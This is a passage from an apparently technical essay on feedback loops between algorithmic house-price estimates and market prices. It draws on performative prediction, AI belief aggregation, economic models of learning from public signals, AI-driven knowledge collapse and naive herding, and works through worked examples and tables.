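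Errors carry over even if reliance never changes, so this loop is separate from the one between reported error and reliance. When both loops run, reliance determines how much of an old error remains, and the remaining error affects what the platform reports.

### Does reliance make the algorithm less accurate?

Malik and Manzoor conclude that it always does. Their algorithm sorts houses into groups with similar features and estimates each house at the average price of its group in the previous period. The estimate can be wrong because values have changed since those sales, because the house has features that the grouping ignores, or because the average of a limited number of prices differs from the group's average true value. Only the last of these depends on reliance. With n sales in a group, its variance is

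[α²σ_z² + (1 − α)²δσ_e²] / n

The α² term comes from the old estimates' errors, which people pass on to prices. The other term comes from luck in individual sales and shrinks as people come to agree.

Malik and Manzoor drop the α² term as negligible because a group contains many sales. The rest of the expression falls as reliance rises, so the true error should fall too. But they add α(2 − α)δσ_e²/n to the true error's value before launch, when they should subtract it, because (1 − α)² equals 1 − α(2 − α). Their conclusion that reliance always increases the true error follows from this mistake.

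With the dropped term restored, reliance lowers the true error when reliance is below about 2δ/A and raises the error when reliance is above that threshold. For a starting error ratio (A) of 4 and an outcome noise share (δ) of 1/6, the threshold is 0.08. The effect is tiny on either side. With 100 sales per group, going from no reliance to full reliance raises the typical error by less than $100, from $19,600 to about $19,700.

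The formula therefore doesn't support Malik and Manzoor's statement that the feedback can continue until sale prices are "entirely random" and unrelated to true values. At full reliance, the formula puts prices about $19,700 from the true value. If true values typically vary by $300,000 from house to house, the correlation between prices and true values would still be 0.998.

The effect is so small because the formula treats the errors within a group as independent, so averaging 100 sales removes nearly all of them. This seems inconsistent with an algorithm that gives every house in a group the same estimate. At full reliance, every house in the group sells for that estimate, so the average price equals it too. Retraining then leaves the estimate unchanged, however far true values have moved. Yet the formula implies that the algorithm can recover true values from prices that people copied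 from it.

In their discussion, Malik and Manzoor imagine a dozen inflated sales that raise the estimates for mid-sized homes in one Austin neighborhood. Later sales would normally correct the mistake, but the overpricing can persist if reliance on the estimates grows faster than the estimates improve.

The paper also points out that reliance gives the platform a reason to use smaller groups. When people follow the estimates, prices scatter less, so a few sales seem enough to establish a group's average. For simplicity, the paper's model keeps the number of groups fixed. In the extreme case of one sale per group, no errors cancel, and the full formula divides the true error by 1 − α² (ignoring luck in individual sales). The same factor appears when all the houses in a market share one error.

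### When every house shares the error

The following calculation is an extension of Malik and Manzoor's model. Suppose true values in a city rise or fall together each round, and the algorithm bases its new estimates on the last round's prices. Let e(t) be the error that all the estimates share in round t, and w the change in true values since the last sales. The prices contain α times the old error, and the algorithm misses the latest change, so

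e(t+1) = αe(t) − w

If the changes are independent from round to round and have variance σ_w², the true error settles where σ_z² = α²σ_z² + σ_w². This gives

σ_z² = σ_w² / (1 − α²)

A reliance of 0.5 makes the true error a third larger than σ_w², and a reliance of 0.9 makes it more than five times as large. As reliance approaches 1, the error grows without limit because people put less and less of what they know about changing values into prices. In this version, prices can lose their connection to true values. If the algorithm also ignores some features of individual houses, the error from those features stays the same and only the shared part grows.

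The reported error is still (1 − α)² times the true error, leaving out luck in individual sales (δ = 0). Let B be σ_w²/σ_e², which is the starting error ratio in this version. The reported error is then B(1 − α)/(1 + α) times the private error, and the precision weight for the next round is

F(α) = (1 + α) / [1 + α + B(1 − α)]

Setting this equal to α gives two fixed points, α = 1 and α = 1/(B − 1). The second is below 1 only if B is above 2. The slope of F is B/2 at full reliance and 2/B at the other fixed point. So when B is above 2, reliance settles at 1/(B − 1) and full reliance is unstable. When B is below 2, reliance rises to 1 and stays there.

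With a constant true error, full reliance was stable for every algorithm, and the market tipped once A fell below 4. Accumulating errors make tipping less likely because the true error grows, which slows the fall in reported error. An algorithm with a starting error ratio of 3 would take the market to full reliance if its true error stayed constant, but to a reliance of only 0.5 if all its errors are shared and carry over.

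Suppose B is 5, so the typical error before anyone uses the estimate is $22,400. Reliance settles at 0.25. The reported error is 3 (typically $17,300) and the true error is 5.33 (typically $23,100). People rely on the estimate more than they should, but their valuations are typically off by $9,500, compared with $10,000 without it.

A more accurate algorithm with a B of 1.5 does much more damage.

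| Round | Reliance | Reported typical error | True typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $12,200 | $12,200 |
| 1 | 0.40 | $8,000 | $13,400 |
| 2 | 0.61 | $6,000 | $15,400 |
| 4 | 0.81 | $3,900 | $21,000 |
| 6 | 0.90 | $2,800 | $28,400 |
| 8 | 0.95 | $2,000 | $38,200 |
| 10 | 0.97 | $1,500 | $51,300 |

After ten rounds, the true typical error is more than four times what it was at launch, while the reported one has fallen by almost 90%. People who rely fully on the algorithm now get less accurate estimates than it gave at launch, whereas in the constant-error version they kept its original accuracy.

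People who knew the true error would settle at a reliance of about 0.37. The true typical error would then be $13,200, and their valuations would typically be off by $8,000. Malik and Manzoor argue that the feedback weakens but does not disappear when people understand it. That also holds in this version, where the error of $13,200 is still above $12,200. They note that each seller would like the platform to hide its estimates for everyone else's houses, but no seller gains from hiding her own. If people could agree on one weight for everybody, they would choose about 0.34, which would improve their valuations by less than $20. Nearly all of the harm therefore comes from believing the reported error.

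These results assume that the true error settles before reliance changes. At a reliance of 0.25, one retraining closes fifteen sixteenths of the gap between the current true error and its settled level. At 0.97, closing half of the gap takes about eleven retrainings.

How quickly people respond to the platform's reported error matters most when reliance is high. Suppose B is 5 and a news story pushes reliance from 0.25 to 0.9. If people respond slowly, the true error grows, the reported error rises with it, and reliance falls back to 0.25. If people respond after every retraining, the platform at first reports a typical error of only $2,300, and reliance rises to 0.95, then 0.98, then 0.99. The reported error then falls faster than the true error can grow. Accumulating errors therefore keep a market from getting stuck at full reliance only if people react slowly to the platform's accuracy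 figures.

### Stable predictions and best predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of retraining on data that earlier predictions have influenced, and distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear once people use it, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest possible error when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

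They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, plus a fifth of a percentage point for every point by which the prediction exceeds 50 percent. Retraining settles at a prediction of 62.5 percent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But a prediction of 66.7 percent has a slightly smaller squared error, 0.2333 compared with 0.2344. That prediction is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 63.3 percent of the time, but the higher prediction also makes the coin easier to predict.

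In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this second way of reducing error "steering," as opposed to "learning."

House prices are a simple case when the weight on the estimate, α, is fixed. If α is below 1, the average sale price equals the estimate only when the estimate equals the true value. The correct estimate is therefore the only stable one, and retraining converges to it if the true value doesn't change. If α is 1, any estimate is stable.

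Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how quickly the model's loss grows as its parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single price estimate scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the reliance α, so this bound equals α and retraining converges when α is below 1.

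The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and to curve upward everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever, because the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses one half.

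Later papers extend these results. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a wider range of problems, and finds that it converges faster in tests. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that algorithms that learn continuously converge to stability if their average excess loss over the best fixed model shrinks to zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* reports convergence results for neural networks, the kind of program behind the Zestimate.

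The basic theory assumes that using the same model again produces the same data, which is not true once people change how much they rely on it. A guarantee of convergence at every fixed level of reliance below 1 therefore gives little assurance if reliance keeps rising. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension that lets trust fall when predictions prove inaccurate, but the concern in the housing loop is that trust rises.

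Predictions can also be accurate without being good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that some public forecast always comes true if the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. An unbroken graph of the outcome against the forecast, running from one side of a square to the other, must touch the diagonal where the two are equal. This result answered economists who thought that public forecasts must defeat themselves.

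*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how predictions influence the data, but finds that such predictions are often undesirable. House prices at full reliance are an extreme example, since every estimate comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

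### Does faster retraining help?

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. At the start, each person receives one private signal about an unknown quantity, and no new information arrives afterwards. In each round:

- Person i's new belief is 1 − α_i times a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, plus α_i times the AI's current output.
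- The AI's new output is ρ times its old output, plus 1 − ρ times a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs.

Here α_i is the person's reliance on the AI. The AI updates quickly when ρ is near 0 and slowly when ρ is near 1. The weights in the AI's average, called training weights, measure how much each group contributes to its training data.

Everyone eventually reaches the same belief. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between this belief and the simple average of all the private signals, which makes the best use of the available information. The gap usually isn't zero because people listen mostly to members of their own group, which can give a large group's opinions more than their share of weight.

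Their formula shows why speed matters. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and any two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. Without the AI, the majority's signals get 78 percent of the weight in the final belief, when they should get 67 percent. Now suppose there is an AI whose training weights match the sizes of the groups.

| Reliance on the AI | Majority's weight with fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Majority's weight with slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
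|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both groups | 72% | 67% |
| 0.01 in the majority, 0.9 in the minority | 88% | 69% |

The fast AI helps in one case and does harm in the other, although its training weights are the same. When minority members rely on it heavily, they pay less attention to one another and more to a summary that already leans toward the majority. The slow AI helps in both cases because its output stays close to what people believed before they influenced one another.

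Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for ρ. If the AI updates faster than the threshold allows, practically no choice of training weights improves learning for every pattern of reliance and every level of segregation in the range they consider. If it updates more slowly, some choices do. This is a demanding standard, and a fast AI that fails it may still improve learning in some cases, but its designers would need to know who relies on it and who listens to whom.

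Adjusting the training weights does not reliably fix the problem. When the majority is twice the size of the minority and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI always makes learning worse if the majority gets more than 80 percent of the training weight. Giving the minority more than half of the weight can help when reliance is low, but only at intermediate levels of segregation. With little segregation it overcorrects, and with a lot of segregation the groups exchange too little information to offset the minority's extra influence.

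The case against fast updating is weaker for house prices. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI that updates gets no new information from the outside world. But house values keep changing, and sale prices contain fresh private information as long as reliance is below 1. In the shared-error version of the housing loop, retraining twice as often halves the variance of the change in values that the algorithm misses each time, which halves the true error at any fixed reliance.

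But it also halves B. A platform that reduces B from 3 to 1.5 by retraining more often moves the market from a reliance of 0.5 to full reliance, and then loses its accuracy. So retraining more often is safe only if something else keeps reliance from rising. Acemoglu and colleagues' theorems don't cover this danger because they hold reliance fixed, and the researchers leave how people would choose it to future work.

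Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Two groups each know about a different topic, and each local AI learns about its topic only from the group that knows it. The local AIs always do better than no AI, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. Much of this advantage depends on the assumption that each local AI learns from the right people. For a property platform, separate algorithms for separate cities would keep one city's errors out of another's estimates, but each algorithm would have fewer sales to learn from. Residents could still come to rely entirely on their city's algorithm.

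### Errors that all push one way

So far, estimates have been as likely to be too high as too low. In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) describe a market in which both kinds of mistake push prices up. They assume a lasting seller's market in which every house sells for the higher of the platform's estimate and the owner's valuation.

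Suppose two neighboring houses are each worth $500,000. The platform values one at $490,000, but its owner and some bidders know it is worth more, and it sells for $500,000. The platform assumes it has priced the building correctly, so it attributes the extra $10,000 to the location and raises its estimates for nearby houses, including the second one.

If the platform instead values the house at $510,000, the owner happily sells at that price. The neighbor sees a house worth $500,000 sell for $10,000 more, concludes that the market has risen, and asks for $510,000 too. When the neighbor's house sells above its estimate, the platform again raises its estimates for the area.

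Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million houses with error ranges from $5,000 to $50,000. Price inflation rose in proportion to the size of the errors and was higher when each sale affected estimates over a larger area. They object that the simulations by Fu and colleagues allow opposite mistakes to cancel out.

The upward push follows from the assumption about sale prices. If estimates are $10,000 too high half of the time and $10,000 too low the other half, choosing the higher figure makes prices $5,000 too high on average. In a weak market, buyers might be able to insist on the lower figure, which would push prices down in the same way. Silaghi and colleagues suggest that the mechanism was a major cause of the American housing boom, but they test it only in simulations. They also leave out limits on what buyers can afford, though they acknowledge that a shortage of money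 could slow or temporarily stop the rise.

Constant upward pressure on prices has a smaller effect when people also weigh their own information. Suppose sellers add $5,000 to every price, on top of the weighted average of the estimate and the true value. If true values don't change, the shared error follows e(t+1) = αe(t) + $5,000 and settles at $5,000/(1 − α), which is about $6,700 at a reliance of 0.25 and $50,000 at a reliance of 0.9. Prices keep rising by $5,000 every round only at full reliance. The market that Silaghi and colleagues describe resembles this case, because an owner's lower valuation never brings a price down.

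An error of this kind would not show up in the platform's accuracy figures. Once the error has settled, estimates and sale prices are too high by the same amount, so the average gap between them is zero and the reported error is no larger than it would be if sellers added nothing.

Silaghi and colleagues propose that platforms publish estimates only for houses whose owners agree to it. Owners who decline would still see their own estimates, but their neighbors would not see them and so would be less likely to raise their own prices after an overpriced sale. In the simulations, inflation was much lower when only 1 percent of owners agreed than when all did. By their reasoning, the rule can remove at most half of the effect if errors in both directions are equally common, because the platform would still misread the sales of houses it had undervalued.

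## How rational agents learn from public signals that their own actions produce

People in the housing loop go wrong because they take the reported error at face value. Economists usually start with people who know how everyone's behavior produced the public signal and who judge its precision correctly. These people still use too little of their private information, but the feedback limits itself because the public signal improves more slowly as they rely on it more.

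### Why learning slows down

Suppose a large new group of people values a standard house in a city each round, and its true value never changes. Each person has a fresh private signal with precision τ_ε and sees a public estimate with precision τ. The weight on the private signal, 1 − α in the housing loop, is

a = τ_ε / (τ_ε + τ)

A statistics office then publishes the group's average valuation, with some noise of its own. Private errors cancel in the average, so the published figure is a times the true value, plus 1 − a times the old public estimate, plus noise. Everyone knows a and the old estimate. They can subtract the part they already knew and divide by a, which leaves the true value plus noise/a. If the noise has precision τ_u, the published figure therefore adds a²τ_u to public precision:

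new τ = τ + τ_u a²

Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, uses this recursion to explain why learning from others is slow. As public precision grows, people put less weight on their own signals, and the next published figure contains less that is new. When τ is large, a is close to τ_ε/τ, so each round adds about τ_uτ_ε²/τ². An addition of that size raises the cube of τ by about 3τ_uτ_ε², whatever τ is. After t rounds, then,

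τ ≈ (3τ_uτ_ε²t)^(1/3)

Increasing precision tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds. Vives (1993), in *How Fast Do Rational Agents Learn?*, found the same slow rate in a market where the price reflects the unknown quantity only through traders' actions.

In the table, private signals and the office's noise both have a typical error of $10,000, and the first public estimate has a typical error of $20,000. The last column shows how accurate the public estimate would become if people kept their reliance at 0.2.

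| Round | Reliance on the public estimate | Its typical error | Its typical error if reliance stayed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 0.47 | $10,600 | $10,600 |
| 10 | 0.70 | $6,600 | $3,900 |
| 100 | 0.85 | $4,200 | $1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | $2,700 | $400 |

Reliance on the public estimate approaches 1 here, as it does when a housing market tips. But by the time people give the estimate 93 percent of the weight, it is accurate enough to justify that weight. In the housing loop, people can rely completely on an estimate that has not become any more accurate.

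Learning never stops. If the precision of public information leveled off, people would keep a fixed weight on their own signals, so every round would add the same amount of information and precision would keep rising.

The slow rate depends on everyone having something to learn. If a tenth of the people know the true value exactly, they ignore the public estimate, and the average weight on private information never falls below 0.1. Each round then adds at least 0.01τ_u to precision, which eventually grows in proportion to time. The rate also depends on what the public record contains. Larson (2011) studied people who see only a summary that combines old and recent actions, and who cannot correct for the influence of earlier actions on later ones. Learning is fast if old actions drop out of the record quickly, but if they don't, precision can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. A property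 record that mixes this month's sales with those of five years ago has some of this problem.

### The cost that nobody counts

Everyone in this model chooses the weight that makes their own valuation most accurate, but relying a little less on the platform's estimate would leave later groups better informed. If the first group in the table lowered its reliance from 0.20 to 0.15, its typical error would rise from $8,940 to $9,010, while the next group's would fall from $7,270 to $7,120. The groups after that would also become more accurate.

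No individual has a reason to rely more on her own signal. Doing so would make her valuation worse, and others would learn nothing from it because one person among millions has no noticeable effect on the published average. Economists call an effect on others that people don't take into account an externality, and this one is an information externality. Vives (1997), in *Learning from Others*, compared the market with a team whose members choose their weights for the common good, and found that people in the market put too little weight on private information.

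Because of the same externality, a better public estimate for one group can leave later groups worse off. Suppose the office's noise has a typical error of only $5,000. If the first group has no public estimate, it relies entirely on its private signals, and the next group gets a public estimate with a typical error of $5,000. If the first group starts with a public estimate as accurate as its private signals, it gives that estimate half the weight, and the next group's public estimate has a typical error of about $7,100. The first group gains from having the estimate, but every later group loses. By the seventh later group, the total losses, measured in squared error, exceed the first group's gain.

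This example requires a whole group to act before anyone sees what the others did. Vives also describes a version in which people learn continuously and better public information at the start always means better public information later. In that version, publication can do lasting harm only if the model includes a further assumption.

### When publishing more leaves people knowing less

In Amador and Weill's *Learning from Prices* (2008), households decide how much to work without knowing exactly how costly the effort will be. Prices depend on both this cost, which is the same everywhere, and the amount of money in the economy. A household sees the average price and tries to work out how much of it reflects the cost of effort.

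Each household also knows how much cash it holds, which is a private clue to the total money supply. A household with plenty of cash will attribute high prices to a large money supply, while one with little cash will attribute them to high costs. What a household learns from the public price therefore depends partly on its private information. Homeowners do something similar when they interpret a neighbor's sale price knowing that the neighbor was in a hurry to sell.

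Let c and m be the precisions of a household's private information about costs and money, and C and M the precisions of public information about them. If households put a weight of a on their private information, the average price provides private information about costs with precision a²m and public information with precision a²M. The weight must therefore satisfy

a = (c + a²m) / (c + a²m + C + a²M)

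The denominator is the total precision of a household's information about costs, and by the same equation it equals c/a + am. A public announcement about costs or money lowers a. Total precision then falls if a is above √(c/m) and rises if a is below it. Since a cannot exceed 1, an announcement can reduce total precision only if households have more private information about money than about costs.

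In the following example c is 1, m is 16 and M is 4.

| Precision of public information about costs | Weight on private information | Total precision of a household's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 5.75 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 21.0 |

If an announcement about costs is four times as precise as a household's own information, everyone ends up knowing less about costs. Its precision has to reach about 13 before households know as much as they did without it. A government that can choose how much to publish should therefore publish either everything it knows or nothing. Amador and Weill show that a government with complete information about a shock should always reveal it.

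The loss is this large because households react to one another. An announcement makes them rely less on private information, so prices contain less of it. Each household's private reading of the price then becomes less useful, so households rely on private information even less. Amador and Weill prove that an announcement would always help if it did not change the private information that households have after seeing prices.

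Public information can do harm in Amador and Weill's model even though nobody in it wants to match anyone else, which Morris and Shin's case against publicity required. Svensson's reassurance about central banks is also weaker in this model. Even if public information about money and costs is as precise as private information about them, a small increase in public information can do harm when households' private information about money is more than four times as precise as their information about costs.

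### More than one equilibrium

Because households react to one another, the same economy can have more than one equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each household's weight is the best response to the weight everyone else uses, so an equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point in the housing loop. If c is 1, m is 80, C is 16 and M is 20, the equation for a has three solutions. Households put a weight of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 on private information, and the total precision of their knowledge is 18, 21 or 42, respectively. They are far better informed in the last case only because they all rely more on their private information and prices reflect it. Amador and Weill prove that several equilibria can exist only if m is more than 27 times c.

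Manzano and Vives (2010), in *Public and Private Learning from Prices, Strategic Substitutability and Complementarity*, find the same pattern in a financial market. Each investor knows their own exposure to an economy-wide risk, such as a fall in a house price index. Like the household's cash, this gives the investor a private clue to why prices are high or low. When the clue is valuable enough, there can be several equilibria, typically three, of which the middle one is unstable. Earlier work assumed that investors' errors about the asset were independent and found two equilibria or none. Manzano and Vives show that at least one equilibrium always exists when the errors are somewhat correlated, which seems realistic if investors read the same company reports.

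A desire to act together is another source of multiple equilibria. Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, consider speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. The attack succeeds only if enough of them join, and a speculator who attacks alone loses money. With a public signal of fixed accuracy, there is a single equilibrium if

σ_x ≤ σ_z²√(2π)

where σ_x and σ_z are the typical errors of private and public signals. Better private information therefore helps to rule out multiple equilibria. Speculators who rely on their own different signals find it hard to predict one another, and they cannot all attack just because everyone expects an attack.

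Angeletos and Werning then let the public signal be the price in a financial market where the speculators trade. People with better private information trade on it more aggressively, so the price becomes more informative as well. Its typical error is

σ_p = γσ_εσ_x²

where γ measures the traders' dislike of risk and σ_ε the randomness in the supply of the asset. Halving the private error cuts the price's error to a quarter.

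This reverses the earlier conclusion. If γ and σ_ε are 1 and private signals have a typical error of 0.5, the price has a typical error of 0.25 and there are several equilibria. If the private error fell to 0.15 while the price's error stayed at 0.25, only one equilibrium would remain. But the price's error also falls, to about 0.02, so speculators can easily predict one another and several equilibria survive. In general, there are several equilibria whenever σ_ε²σ_x³ is below 1/(γ²√(2π)), which always holds when the noise is small enough.

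### Can people reason their way to an equilibrium?

Even when a model has only one equilibrium, there is still the question of how people would find it. The economist Roger Guesnerie proposed a demanding test that assumes only that everyone is rational, understands the model, and knows this about everyone else. An equilibrium passes if reasoning from those assumptions rules out every other outcome.

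Desgranges and Heinemann (2008), in *Strongly Rational Expectations Equilibria, Endogenous Acquisition of Information and the Grossman–Stiglitz Paradox*, apply the test to firms that don't know their production costs. Each firm buys a private signal about costs and also learns from the market price, which reflects what other firms know. In one example, a firm would buy a signal with a precision of 0.9 if it expected no other firm to buy one, and no firm will buy a more precise signal than that. If all the others bought signals with a precision of 0.9, the price would be informative enough that a firm would buy a precision of only about 0.31, so no firm will buy less than that. Knowing these limits, firms can rule out anything above about 0.83, then anything below about 0.40. The range keeps narrowing until only the equilibrium precision, 0.62, is left.

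When demand is less noisy, the price is more informative and the reasoning can fail. In another example, firms that expect everyone else to buy 0.9 would buy nothing. The reasoning then alternates between 0 and 0.9 and rules out nothing in between, although the model still has exactly one equilibrium.

The test sets a limit on how informative the price can be. If firms have a fixed amount of private information, the equilibrium passes only if the price is less precise than a private signal. If they buy information at a constant cost per unit of precision, the price must be less than half as precise as the signal they buy. The limit is stricter because a firm can then respond to an informative price both by giving its own signal less weight and by buying a less precise signal, which makes its behavior harder for others to predict. Desgranges and Heinemann find that information published from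 outside the market has the opposite effect, because it does not depend on what firms expect of one another.

This resembles a result for the housing loop, where a fixed point with less than full reliance is stable when reliance is under one half. Reliance is under one half exactly when the platform reports a larger error than people's own, so both conditions require the public signal to look less precise than a private one.

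The resemblance is limited, because firms judge the precision of the price correctly, while homeowners use a reported precision that is too high. In the housing loop, a small rise in reliance leads to a further rise of 2α times its size, so an unstable market drifts steadily in one direction. When firms buy information at a constant cost, a small rise in what a firm expects others to buy lowers its own purchase by a multiple of that rise, equal to twice the ratio of the price's precision to the private signal's. Unstable reasoning therefore overshoots in alternating directions. Full reliance is always stable in the constant-error housing loop, but in the firms' market a more informative price makes the stability test harder to pass.

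### When private information costs money

When people have to pay for private information, good public information can discourage them from gathering any. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the resulting paradox in 1980. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, nobody would pay to become informed, because they could learn the same things from prices. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no private information. Prices therefore cannot be fully revealing while information is costly. Desgranges and Heinemann show that for an equilibrium to pass Guesnerie's test, its price must reveal even less than this argument allows.

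In the slow-learning model, the result depends on the cost of the first small amount of private information. A person's expected squared error is one divided by their total precision. If public precision is τ and they have no signal of their own, the first small amount of private precision reduces that error at a rate of 1/τ². Suppose private precision costs 0.04 per unit, in the same units as squared error. People then buy some only if 1/τ² is above 0.04, or equivalently if τ is below 5. They buy just enough to bring their total precision to 5, so a better public estimate reduces what they spend but does not make them better informed. Once public precision reaches 5, nobody buys private precision and the public estimate stops improving.

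Vives reports that people eventually learn the truth only if the first bit of information costs practically nothing. Even then, they learn more slowly than they would if information were free.

In these models, people buy less information when others buy more. Economists have looked for cases where people instead buy more when others do. Manzano and Vives find this in their market only at the middle equilibrium, which is unstable, and conclude that Grossman and Stiglitz's result is robust.

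The feedback is self-limiting because people have more reason to investigate privately when public information gets worse, and what they find improves the public record. This correction fails if people need public knowledge to use what they find out for themselves.

### AI advice and shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model on that possibility. People need general knowledge, which a community shares, and specific knowledge of their own situation. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms, but these are useless without an understanding of diseases. Effort produces specific knowledge and, as a by-product, a little general knowledge for everyone else. A programmer who tracks down an unusual bug mainly wants to fix her own software, but if she posts the solution, thousands of others can use it. She gains almost nothing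 when they do, so she ignores the benefit to them when deciding how hard to work.

In the model, AI gives each person accurate advice about their own situation. This makes effort less worthwhile, and in the basic version it adds nothing to general knowledge. People use the advice correctly, so it never harms them in the period when they receive it, but it harms those who follow because less effort now leaves them with less general knowledge. General knowledge can also shrink because it goes out of date as the world changes. In Vives's model, by contrast, the truth stays fixed and public precision can only grow.

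The model can collapse if effort responds strongly enough to its payoff. The critical elasticity is 4, meaning that effort falls by 4 percent when its payoff falls by 1 percent. The number comes from comparing two rates when general knowledge is scarce. Let X be the precision of general knowledge. When X is small, the precision lost each period as the world changes is proportional to X². The payoff to effort is proportional to √X, because that is how the chance of getting the general part of a task right depends on X. With an elasticity of E, effort is then proportional to X^(E/2). For very small X, this is enough to replace what is lost if E/2 is below 2, which means that E is below 4. (It is a coincidence that the housing loop's starting error ratio has the same threshold.)

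If the elasticity is below 4, a community's general knowledge settles at a single positive level, provided the community starts with some. Better AI lowers that level gradually.

If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a critical level, general knowledge has three fixed points: zero, a high level, and an unstable threshold between them. A community that starts above the threshold moves to the high level, and one that starts below it loses its general knowledge. As the AI becomes more accurate, the threshold rises and the high level falls until they meet at the critical accuracy and disappear. Every community then ends at zero, so a small improvement in AI can cause a large fall in knowledge. The two lower fixed points of the housing loop disappear in the same way when an algorithm becomes too accurate.

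Long-run welfare can rise at first as the AI becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls. This happens whether elasticity is above or below the threshold, but only elasticity above it produces a sudden collapse. In very large communities with an elasticity of 5, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is about five sixths of the level that causes collapse. Better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare, because they increase general knowledge and make effort more worthwhile.

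A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a two-phase policy. A temporary moratorium on such AI would let general knowledge recover past the watershed, and a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy would follow. The moratorium has to start before general knowledge reaches zero, because at that point nobody in the model has a reason to make an effort, with or without AI.

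Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people may neglect shared knowledge but doubt that collapse is likely. One of their objections is that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge. This is a fair objection to the basic model, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's help in designing new proteins. In an extension, they let AI generate some general knowledge on its own. Collapse remains possible if this knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human effort, but some knowledge survives. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that people within each generation of the model are identical and that generations never overlap. Older people who keep learning and teaching regardless of the immediate payoff would keep effort above some minimum, which would rule out complete collapse.

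The evidence is mixed too. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The model predicts such a fall if people stop solving problems in public. But some discussion may have moved to private chats and company websites, and people may have spent the time they saved on harder problems whose solutions they share.

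They mainly object that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the prediction of collapse depends on it. They propose measuring how much effort falls as AI becomes more accurate. The threshold of 4, however, concerns how much effort falls when its payoff falls. If better AI barely changes the payoff to effort in an occupation, effort there could barely fall even with an elasticity far above 4.

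## What happens when learners misread where the public signal comes from

Rational learners may learn slowly from a public record, but they know which part of each new figure repeats an old one. People who miss the repetition can become certain of something false. The homeowner makes this kind of mistake when she treats sale prices as an independent check on the estimate that helped set them.

### Counting the same evidence many times

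Suppose six surveyors inspect a house one after another to find out whether its foundations are sinking. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each surveyor publishes the odds she arrives at, and later surveyors see all earlier figures. The foundations are sinking, but the first surveyor happens to find evidence that favors sound foundations by four to one. Each of the others finds evidence that favors sinking by two to one.

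A rational surveyor combines her own evidence with only the latest published odds, because those already include the older ones. Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who instead assume that everyone before them acted only on private information. A naive surveyor therefore multiplies all the earlier odds together and then adds her own evidence.

| Surveyor | Own evidence | Odds if all are rational | Odds if all are naive |
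|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 for sound | 4 to 1 for sound | 4 to 1 for sound |
| 2 | 2 to 1 for sinking | 2 to 1 for sound | 2 to 1 for sound |
| 3 | 2 to 1 for sinking | Even | 4 to 1 for sound |
| 4 | 2 to 1 for sinking | 2 to 1 for sinking | 16 to 1 for sound |
| 5 | 2 to 1 for sinking | 4 to 1 for sinking | 256 to 1 for sound |
| 6 | 2 to 1 for sinking | 8 to 1 for sinking | 65,536 to 1 for sound |

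The sixth naive surveyor counts the first inspection sixteen times and her own once. In general, person t counts the first signal 2^(t−2) times, the second signal half as often, and so on.

Rational people rarely become this confident in a wrong answer. Eyster and Rabin prove that if two answers start out equally likely, a rational person has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming 99 percent sure of the wrong one, whatever she observes. In their simulations, the tenth naive person assigned a probability of 5 percent or less to the right answer in about 11 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for rational people. They also prove that naive beliefs always end in certainty, right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in that proof and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

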